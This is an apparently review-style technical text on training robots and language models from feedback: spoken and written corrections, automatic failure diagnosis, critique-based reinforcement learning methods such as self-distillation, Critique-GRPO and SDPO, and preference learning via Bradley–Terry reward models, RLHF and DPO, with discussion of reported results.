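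An edit can also change more than one thing. A ceramic mug differs from a glass one in material, but it is also opaque and easier to see against the table. If the policy struggles with transparent objects, training it on more materials may help only if some of them are transparent.

Two causes can also act together. Suppose the robot fails only when the mug is glass and the room is dark. Changing either the mug or the lighting would fix the attempt, so a search for the smallest edit has two equally good answers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no unique answer and ask the user to check the proposed concept. Their search also covers only concepts that are on a list prepared in advance and that an image editor can change, so it would miss a cause such as a worn gripper.

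### Spoken and written corrections

Someone watching a robot can also tell it what to do differently. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu et al., 2024) makes this possible by dividing the policy in two. A high-level policy chooses short instructions, such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy turns them into movements. A person's correction, such as "move the left arm towards me", replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the robot responds at once. The system also stores the correction with the recent camera images, and later fine-tunes the high-level policy to give similar instructions by itself. The method is like HG-DAgger, but with sentences as the actions.

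On real two-armed tasks such as packing a bag, spoken corrections raised the robot's success rate from 15% to 50%. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 45% of the time without live help. But fine-tuning leaves the low-level policy unchanged, so a correction works only if the robot can already perform the movement. To teach these movements, operators described their actions into a microphone as they demonstrated, and pressed a pedal to mark corrections. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that the method needs such specially collected data.

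One sentence can sometimes correct a policy without retraining. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) began by classifying the failures of two vision-language-action models on unfamiliar instructions in simulation. One annotator assigned each failing instruction to one of four types.

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
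| Picks the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but misjudges distance or force | 23% | 22% |
| Completes the first step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

Their method addresses only the third type. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds that movement to the policy's own actions. In simulation, this fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones.

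After researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, one sentence of feedback per group of ten attempts raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two familiar set-ups, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Success stayed at 0 out of 30 for both folding a shirt and stacking boxes, because the robot failed to carry out the plan in those tasks, which a small extra movement couldn't fix.

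The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so other people might do worse. A correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. When Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts at a microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail. The policy doesn't learn from the corrections, and someone has to write a new sentence for each new change in the robot's surroundings.

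A policy may also react to the presence of a correction without following its content. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a policy that changed its planned movement whenever it received feedback about a drift, but moved the same way when the feedback was reversed. The policy trained in the paper did follow the content.

The timing of a correction also matters. If the robot had already carried out three short sequences of movements for the wrong task, correcting the instruction led to success in only 7% of attempts. The success rate rose to 91% when the robot retraced those movements before following the corrected instruction, because this returned it to states from which it could do the new task.

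### Automatic explanations of failure

Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, could diagnose failures without a person. In tests from 2025, they were much better at noticing a failure than at explaining it. For *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,202 attempts by real robots, most of them under human control, and had people label what went wrong. They tested 16 models on 500 of these attempts and fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the rest.

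| Multiple-choice question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attempt fail? | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| At which moment was failure imminent? | 48% | 31% | 93% |
| In which part of the task did it begin? | 33% | 10% | 93% |
| What type of failure was it? | 41% | 37% | 91% |

Even the high scores on the first question may mean little. About 87% of attempts in the dataset failed, so if the test had a similar mix, a model that always answered "failed" would score almost as well. The fine-tuned model's results are much better, but at least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appeared in its training data, and it chose from four broad types of failure. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier systems for relying on such fixed lists, which have the model classify a failure rather than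 explain it.

Recognising the type of failure isn't enough to correct it. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to write the same kind of correction as a person, from the same videos. Its corrections rescued none of the failures in up to ten attempts each. A stronger model or a better prompt might do better, but they doubt this would close the gap with human corrections. They cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and still misjudged heights, angles and timing.

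Automatic diagnosis has helped robots complete tasks. Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuned model monitored a robot and drew arrows and other symbols on the camera image when it detected a failure. Success on three new tasks rose from about 52% to 73–75%, depending on how the robot followed the symbols, with 63 attempts per method. In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model checks the robot every ten steps and supplies recovery movements, which raised the success rates of two fairly strong policies by 8% and 4%.

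A poor diagnosis can make a robot perform worse. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to check a robot's plan and each completed step. If the model classified either as a failure, the robot used the model's explanation to plan again, up to three times. They compared the original model with Guardian, a version fine-tuned on about 36,000 examples, many of them artificial failures. In some real-robot tests, people moved or swapped objects during the attempt.

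| Model that checks the robot | Simulation | Real robot, undisturbed | Real robot, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Ordinary model | 49% | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 54% | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Without disturbances, checks by the ordinary model lowered success on the real robot. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in telling success from failure. When failures were common, even these unreliable checks helped. Some of the benefit probably came from the chance to try again, which the robot without a checking model didn't have. On three sets of real-robot examples, Guardian was right 77% to 86% of the time about whether a step had succeeded, but these scores don't measure whether its explanations were right.

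In all three systems, the diagnosis improves the current attempt but not the policy, so the robot can make the same mistake again later. Pacaud and colleagues leave training on the explanations to future work. *CoachSI* (2026) improves the policy indirectly. A vision-language model acts as a coach, monitoring the robot and repeatedly giving it the next unfinished step as an instruction. The system saves the successful attempts, replaces the step instructions with the original task, and fine-tunes the policy on these relabelled attempts together with human demonstrations. The policy then runs without the coach. Because the system discards failed attempts, bad instructions from the coach mostly waste robot time instead of entering the training data.

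## Written critiques as training data for language models

A critique can improve one of a language model's answers without improving the model, much as automatic diagnoses helped robots through a single attempt but left their policies unchanged. Suppose the model answers the train question with "2 hours 75 minutes", and a person replies that an hour has only 60 minutes. The model may well change its answer to "2 hours 35 minutes", because the critique is now part of the text it is continuing. But the next user will ask a new question without supplying a critique, so training has to use critiques of old answers to improve the model's first attempts.

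### Better revisions without better first attempts

The obvious method is to reward the model for both its first attempt and its revision. Song and colleagues tried this with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using critiques written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. One of their tasks was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle with five speakers, each of whom always tells the truth or always lies. After training, the model solved 64% of the puzzles once it had received a critique, up from 12%. But it solved only 35% at the first attempt, slightly fewer than the 37% it solved when trained on first attempts alone, without critiques.

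When a revision succeeds, GRPO raises its probability given the question, the failed answer and the critique, but doesn't directly raise its probability given the question alone. The model can therefore earn a high total reward by relying on the critique.

Training with critiques sometimes improves first attempts too. In Binary Matrix, the model finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. The untrained model solved about one puzzle in 1,000. Training without critiques raised its first-attempt accuracy to 12.5%, while training with critiques and rewarding both the first attempt and the revision raised it to 95%. This is possibly because the critiques led to the first successes, and the method the model learned for its revisions also worked without critiques.

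### Fine-tuning on revisions

An early solution was to treat good revisions as demonstrations. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used this recipe to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts:

1. A model writes a summary.
2. A crowd worker writes a critique of its most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions with the critique in view.
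4. The model estimates which revision best incorporates the critique.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone.

The last step addresses the central problem by removing the critique from the input. It uses the same loss as behaviour cloning, but the person wrote a comment instead of a complete summary.

Human evaluators compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people. The fine-tuned models each trained on 5,000 examples.

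| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the chosen revisions | 31.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the difference between the last two rows. Training on the revisions still worked at least as well as training on the human summaries, even though evaluators rated the human summaries more highly. Scheurer and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3 could imitate the revisions more closely. When they also trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, evaluators preferred the result to the human summary 50.8% of the time.

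The recipe requires a model that can act on a critique. In a simpler test, GPT-3 models had to remove specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Results with Llama-3.1-8B show that much smaller models can now use critiques.

### Reinforcement learning from revisions

Fine-tuning on chosen revisions teaches the model nothing from the revisions that failed. Song and colleagues therefore weight each revision by its reward. The model answers a question $x_0$ several times, receives a critique of each wrong answer and writes revisions $y_1^1, \dots, y_1^N$. Their self-distillation method then changes the parameters in the direction

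$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R(y_1^i) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a baseline. The probability is conditional on the question alone, so a good revision becomes more probable as a first attempt.

The choice of baseline decides whether the model learns anything when the critiques work well. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revisions as the baseline. If one of eight first attempts is right and all eight revisions are right after critiques, every revision's reward equals that average, so each has zero advantage and the model learns nothing from them.

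| Baseline | Value of $b$ | Weight on each revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the revisions | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward of the first attempts | 0.125 | 0.875 |

If each revision's reward is compared with the average reward of the revisions, eight correct revisions all get zero weight, and the model learns nothing from them even when it usually gets the question wrong. A better critic would make this happen more often. If the comparison is with the average reward of the first attempts instead, a correct revision's weight falls to zero only once the model answers the question correctly without a critique.

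The baseline could also be the reward of the attempt that led to each revision. Song and colleagues show that this is usually noisier. It also gives the revision zero weight when both it and the original attempt are right, even if most of the model's other attempts at that question fail.

Learning from the revisions is also difficult because the model wrote them after seeing a critique, and some would be extremely improbable without it. To estimate the effect on first-attempt success without bias, the algorithm would have to multiply each revision's weight by $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ includes the failed answer and the critique. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the absolute logarithm of this ratio averaged about 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole answer, a factor of more than $10^{61}$, so a single answer could dominate the update. Song and colleagues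 leave the ratio out and accept some bias. In their tests, this was more stable than including the ratio, even with a limit on its size. Copying only the correct revisions, as in the early recipe, also did worse than their method.

### Learning to predict the critique

Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique itself. Alongside the usual reinforcement learning, it minimises

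$$-\log \pi_\theta(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0),$$

where $y_0$ is the model's answer and $c_0$ is the critique it received. For the train question, the model would learn to follow "2 hours 75 minutes" with a remark that an hour has 60 minutes.

Training a model to predict critiques lets it learn from every critique, even when all its attempts and revisions fail. It is less obvious why this should improve its answers. Song and colleagues argue that the model uses the same internal representation to answer questions and to criticise answers. When successes are rare, training on rewards barely changes some parts of this representation, but training to predict critiques does change them. Their proof covers a simplified model early in training, and doesn't show that these changes lead to more correct answers.

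Feedback modelling also lets the model criticise and revise its own answers when no outside critic is available. In tests with up to five rounds, most of the improvement came in the first few.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and stories

The table shows only first attempts, made with no critique available. For the two mathematics tests, the model was trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems.

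| Test | Untrained | Reward for first attempts | Reward for attempts and revisions | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
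| LitBench stories, scored 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles but modest in mathematics. On MATH500, the model solved about 11 more of the 500 problems when trained with self-distillation than with reward alone, and about 20 more with feedback modelling. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test questions closely resemble the training questions. A program generated the puzzles for both training and testing, whereas the training and test problems in mathematics came from different collections. A language model scored the stories, so the last row doesn't show whether people would prefer them.

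To test whether the critique's content mattered, they replaced it with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse on MATH500 and on Knights and Knaves after this change. With ordinary GRPO on attempts and revisions, the change made little difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves. So on that task, the critique's content mattered only when the training method could transfer it to the first attempt.

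### Mixing revisions with first attempts

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Critique-GRPO, which requests revisions only when all the first attempts at a question fail. It adds a few of the revisions to the group of first attempts, preferring correct ones, and subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward. Because the group includes failed attempts, there is still a learning signal when all the added revisions are correct, so the method doesn't need a separate baseline. It also gives extra weight to tokens in the revisions that the model would otherwise be unlikely to write.

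The researchers trained two models on 4,000 mathematics questions with different kinds of critique. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques. The scores are averages over eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Feedback on failed answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "Incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
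| Step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Step-by-step critiques added about four points to the reward-only score. But feedback consisting only of the word "incorrect" produced roughly two-fifths of that gain, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making another attempt and learning from the best results.

The average also gives small tests a lot of influence. For Qwen2.5-7B, over four-fifths of the gain from step-by-step critiques comes from two competition tests, where the model solved 11 more of the 70 problems. On MATH500, it scored 77.8% with critiques and 78.4% with reward alone.

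A further experiment started from reward alone and added the parts of the method one by one. Including one random critique-guided revision raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions raised it by another 0.7. Giving extra weight to unfamiliar tokens added 3.1 points. That weighting requires revisions, so the critiques may have contributed to this gain too, but how the model learned from the revisions clearly mattered.

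Timing also mattered. The model scored 43.2% when the researchers completed ordinary GRPO training before fine-tuning it on revisions of its remaining failures, and 47.1% when they combined GRPO with learning from revisions throughout training.

### Rescoring an attempt instead of rewriting it

The model can also learn from feedback without writing a revision. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its context. The teacher recomputes the probability of each token in the original attempt. In the example above, the model gives "75" a lower probability after "2 hours" when its context includes the remark about 60 minutes, so training makes that token less probable when no feedback is present.

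In their coding tests, the feedback was automatic. It consisted of program output, such as an error message with its line number, and a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt. Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% on 131 competition problems when trained with their method and 41.2% when trained with GRPO. It scored 42.7% when fine-tuned on correct solutions it had written after seeing the feedback.

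SDPO uses more information than GRPO and also judges each token separately. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues tested a version of SDPO that averages the token judgements into one number per attempt. It did better than GRPO but worse than full SDPO, so both changes helped.

They also varied the feedback and measured accuracy after 60 training steps.

| Feedback used to rescore the attempt | Accuracy |
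|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus a separate copy of the failed attempt | 44.5% |

The best result needed both the diagnosis and an example of success. Repeating the failed attempt made the model's judgements too similar to its original choices.

Program output, unlike a person's critique, is often available when the model is in use. An assistant that can run its code may be able to fix an error before the user sees it, so a perfect first attempt is less important.

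### When moving towards a better teacher makes things worse

A model that has read the feedback usually answers better, but imitating that model can still lower the reward in the short run. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can happen with the kind of objective that SDPO uses.

| | Excellent answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward |
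|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Model after a small step towards the teacher | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.38 |

The teacher is better than the model on average, but the two differ most on the mediocre answer. The update therefore mainly reduces that answer's probability, and most of the probability it removes goes to the bad answer.

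Agrawal and colleagues propose an alternative, DistIL, that trains the model to predict what the teacher would write at each point in the model's own attempts. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a small step with this objective improves the model if the teacher is better. The method needs only samples from the teacher, so a human expert could in principle supply them. In tests on science questions, DistIL generally did better than SDPO, whose results varied more in longer training runs. In biology, the SDPO-trained model's chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 steps.

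### The critique or the critic's knowledge

A critique from a stronger model may help because it identifies the mistake, or because it contains part of the stronger model's solution. Song and colleagues didn't give Qwen3-235B the correct answers, but the model could often work them out. Of the three critiques they print, one lists the squares on the shortest path and another gives the correct total for a sum. The third, for a Knights and Knaves puzzle, points out circular reasoning without revealing who is lying.

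Their test using only "correct" and "incorrect" as feedback removed both the diagnosis and any leaked solution, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also didn't compare their methods with fine-tuning Llama directly on Qwen3-235B's solutions, which would show whether critiques are a better way to use the larger model's knowledge than demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the explanation matters. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They gave the model different critiques of these failures and counted how many of the questions it then solved.

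| Critique | Failed questions then solved |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

Knowing the final answer therefore didn't help the model correct its solution, which is surprising because the model could have copied the answer. This suggests that leaked final answers don't explain why the longer critiques worked, though those critiques might still contain parts of GPT-4o's method.

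A stronger critic doesn't seem to be necessary, however. Qwen3-8B reached an average of 68.1% by learning from its own critiques, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.0% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write them, and 47.1% with GPT-4o's. SDPO also improves a model without a stronger one, although program output and successful attempts give the model information it didn't have when it first answered.

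The learner still has to be good enough to use the feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was apparently too weak to evaluate its own attempts reliably.

### Wrong critiques

A correct reward can limit the damage from a wrong critique. In self-distillation, if a critique leads to a wrong revision, the revision gets a reward of 0 and therefore a zero or negative weight. The learner also doesn't revise answers that were already right, which protects them from mistaken objections. These two safeguards may explain how Critique-GRPO succeeded even though Zhang and colleagues classed only 60% of GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques as valid.

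The protection is incomplete because a right answer can follow bad reasoning. In the Knights and Knaves example that Song and colleagues print, the revision includes a discussion of each speaker and a claim that a process of elimination is possible. It then gives the right answer without the elimination steps, and self-distillation would reward all of this text.

Other methods have less protection:

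- Feedback modelling trains the model to predict every critique, whether it is right or wrong.
- With step-by-step critiques, Critique-GRPO takes the reward from the critique's verdict. A critic that accepts a wrong answer therefore causes the model to learn it.
- SDPO follows the feedback without checking whether doing so improves the answer. Hübotter and colleagues found that adding GRPO's reward signal helped their smallest model, but slightly reduced the accuracy of larger ones.
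- The early recipe selects the revision that best incorporates the critique. If the critique is wrong, this favours the revision that repeats the error most faithfully.

These weaknesses matter most for tasks such as summaries and advice, where a program can't check the answer. Song and colleagues didn't deliberately vary how often the critic was wrong, so their experiments don't show how accurate a critic needs to be. Zhang and colleagues justify their method with the hidden-solution example, which assumes that the critique correctly locates the first mistake.

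### Evidence from human critics

Models or programs generated the reported critiques in the three reinforcement learning approaches. Scheurer and colleagues used critiques written by people and measured how much those critiques improved the revisions.

| Summary | Preferred to the first draft | Addresses the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
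| Best of five revisions with a critique | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The critique made the model much more likely to fix the problem the person identified, but evaluators preferred the result only slightly more often. Much of the improvement came from asking the model to try again, and some from choosing among its revisions. The fine-tuning comparison doesn't include a model trained on revisions written without critiques, so it can't show how much of the final model's improvement came from the critiques.

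Who writes the critiques may also matter. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier version of the work, a model fine-tuned using 100 critiques written by the researchers beat the instruction-tuned model. With 100 critiques from crowd workers, the fine-tuned model did worse than the instruction-tuned one. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this is partly because the researchers had often described what the revised summary should contain, while the crowd workers' comments were more varied.

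The study doesn't show that critiques save human effort. The same workers wrote critiques, compared pairs of summaries and wrote ideal summaries, and the whole project, including evaluations, cost $40,000. Without separate costs or times for each task, we can't tell whether 5,000 critiques were cheaper to collect than 5,000 human-written summaries, which were slightly less effective as training data.

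## Learning from pairwise preferences

Comparing two attempts takes a person little effort, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the learner needs many answers to work out how good an attempt is.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every attempt has a score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one attempt to the other:

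$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_1)}}{e^{r(\tau_1)} + e^{r(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big).$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, people should choose the first attempt 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, the designer minimises

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(\tau^+,\,\tau^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau^+) - r_\phi(\tau^-)\big),$$

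where $\tau^+$ is the attempt the person preferred and $\tau^-$ is the other one. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first attempt and 1.31 if they chose the second. The pressure on the score difference equals the probability that the model had given to the rejected attempt. It is therefore 0.27 after the expected choice and 0.73 after the surprising one.

A reward model can score a video clip of a robot by adding up the rewards it predicts for each step, so it learns to reward single steps from judgements of whole clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, someone should choose a clip that scores 10 points lower only once in 22,000 comparisons, so one careless answer adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people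 answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

### Training with or without a reward model

The designer can use the reward model in place of a person and train the policy by reinforcement learning. For a language model with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

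The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. A response that is ten times as probable under the current policy as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ loses $2.3\beta$ points.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in 2023, starting from the known solution to the objective above:

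$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives each 50%, and their scores are 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first response 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that response 99.995%.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

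$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The designer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

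If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the policy implies an 80% chance that the person would prefer the response they chose when $\beta = 1$, but only a 53% chance when $\beta = 0.1$. The policy therefore has to change more to fit the same data when $\beta$ is small.

DPO resembles supervised learning. It needs recorded preference pairs and a copy of the reference policy, but no new responses during training. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, the policy must keep producing responses for the reward model to score.

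### The founding experiments

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons were enough to train neural-network policies for tasks that take millions of actions to learn. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the one they preferred, or marked the pair as equal or impossible to compare. The policy continued training while a reward model learned from the latest answers.

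| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but often below reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
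| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Kept level much of the time |

The average answer took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, labour cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and computing about \$25. Collecting even fewer labels would therefore have saved little money overall.

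"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared human feedback with answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, it took between one and two human answers to match one from the program. On most Atari games, human feedback did about as well as the program's or slightly worse. Human feedback did better on Enduro, where random exploration rarely passes another car. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, whereas the game's reward gave the learner little guidance early on. The human-feedback results come from single training runs, and one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robot tasks.

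Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varied a lot. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. Longer clips were more informative per answer but less informative per frame. Very short clips saved little time, because people first had to understand what was happening.

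Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later applied the same approach to language models in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They started with a model fine-tuned on human summaries of Reddit posts, collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them and optimised the policy with PPO. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), people preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from the reference summaries.

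In 2022, OpenAI applied the recipe to general requests with InstructGPT. People ranked between four and nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. People preferred the models trained on preferences to models of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations. They also preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

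In both projects, preference training started from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The comparisons therefore show that preferences add something to demonstrations, but not how well preferences would work alone or what spending the same money on more demonstrations would have achieved.

### When preferences cost little more than rewards

A learner that sees rewards could always work out the preferences, but not the other way round, so learning from preferences might seem much harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it often isn't. They place a program between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people giving feedback. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for an attempt, the program does the following:

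1. It checks whether all the reward functions that fit the earlier answers roughly agree about this attempt.
2. If they do, it returns that reward without asking anyone.
3. If they don't, it has people compare the attempt many times with one fixed attempt, and turns the share of wins into a score. For example, winning 73% of the comparisons means a score 1 point above the fixed attempt's.
4. It discards the reward functions that don't fit the new score.

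If the algorithm can tolerate small errors in the rewards, it needs no more attempts than it would with a true reward. The number of comparisons people must make depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate it has to be, not on how many attempts the algorithm makes. A robot might therefore practise a million times while people make only a few thousand comparisons.

The guarantee can still require a huge number of comparisons when one attempt is far better than the other. The number grows as $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities. If people compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest difference is 1, where the slope is 0.20 and $1/\alpha^2$ is 26. If they compare attempts of ten such steps, the difference can reach 10 and $1/\alpha^2$ can be about 485 million. At that difference,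 people would choose the better attempt almost every time, so their answers would provide very little information about how much better it was. Comparing everything with one fixed attempt makes this more likely, because that attempt comes from a random policy and the learner soon surpasses it.

The program also has to know the curve that converts score differences into preference probabilities. Suppose people prefer an excellent result to an ordinary one 60% of the time, an ordinary one to a bad one 75% of the time, and an excellent one to a bad one 82% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two score differences are 0.41 and 1.10. A different curve could produce the same percentages from differences of 0.5 and 0.9. Now suppose a risky action leads to an excellent result 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, while a safe action always leads to an ordinary one. The safe action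 is better under Bradley–Terry, but the risky action is better under the other curve. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when the curve is unknown, even if there are only two candidates.

Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three summaries A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by looking for a policy that people prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other policy. In this example, that policy would choose each summary a third of the time. Finding it means solving a game between two learners, which can take more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

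### Choosing which pairs to show people

Many comparisons teach the learner nothing new. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a method from experimental design to choose which pairs to compare. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and describes each pair by $x$, the difference between its two attempts' features. In a simplified version of the method, a matrix $V$ starts as the identity matrix and records what the learner has already asked about. Each comparison adds $xx^\top$ to $V$, and the learner then chooses the pair that would increase the determinant of $V$ most.

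Suppose the two features are time on a rug and distance from a goal. After one comparison of attempts that differ by one unit of rug time, the determinant is 2. Another such comparison would raise it to 3, whereas a comparison of attempts that differ by one unit of distance would raise it to 4. The method therefore selects the distance comparison next.

The learner collects a batch of pairs before requesting any comparisons, so several people can answer at once. It then selects pairs until they are as informative, by this measure, as one comparison of every pair in the batch. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method matched reinforcement learning with the true reward and used far fewer comparisons than a version that requested one for every pair. However, a program gave all the answers, and this is one of the simplest control tasks. In the worst case, the kind of guarantee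 that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give still requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of rounds.

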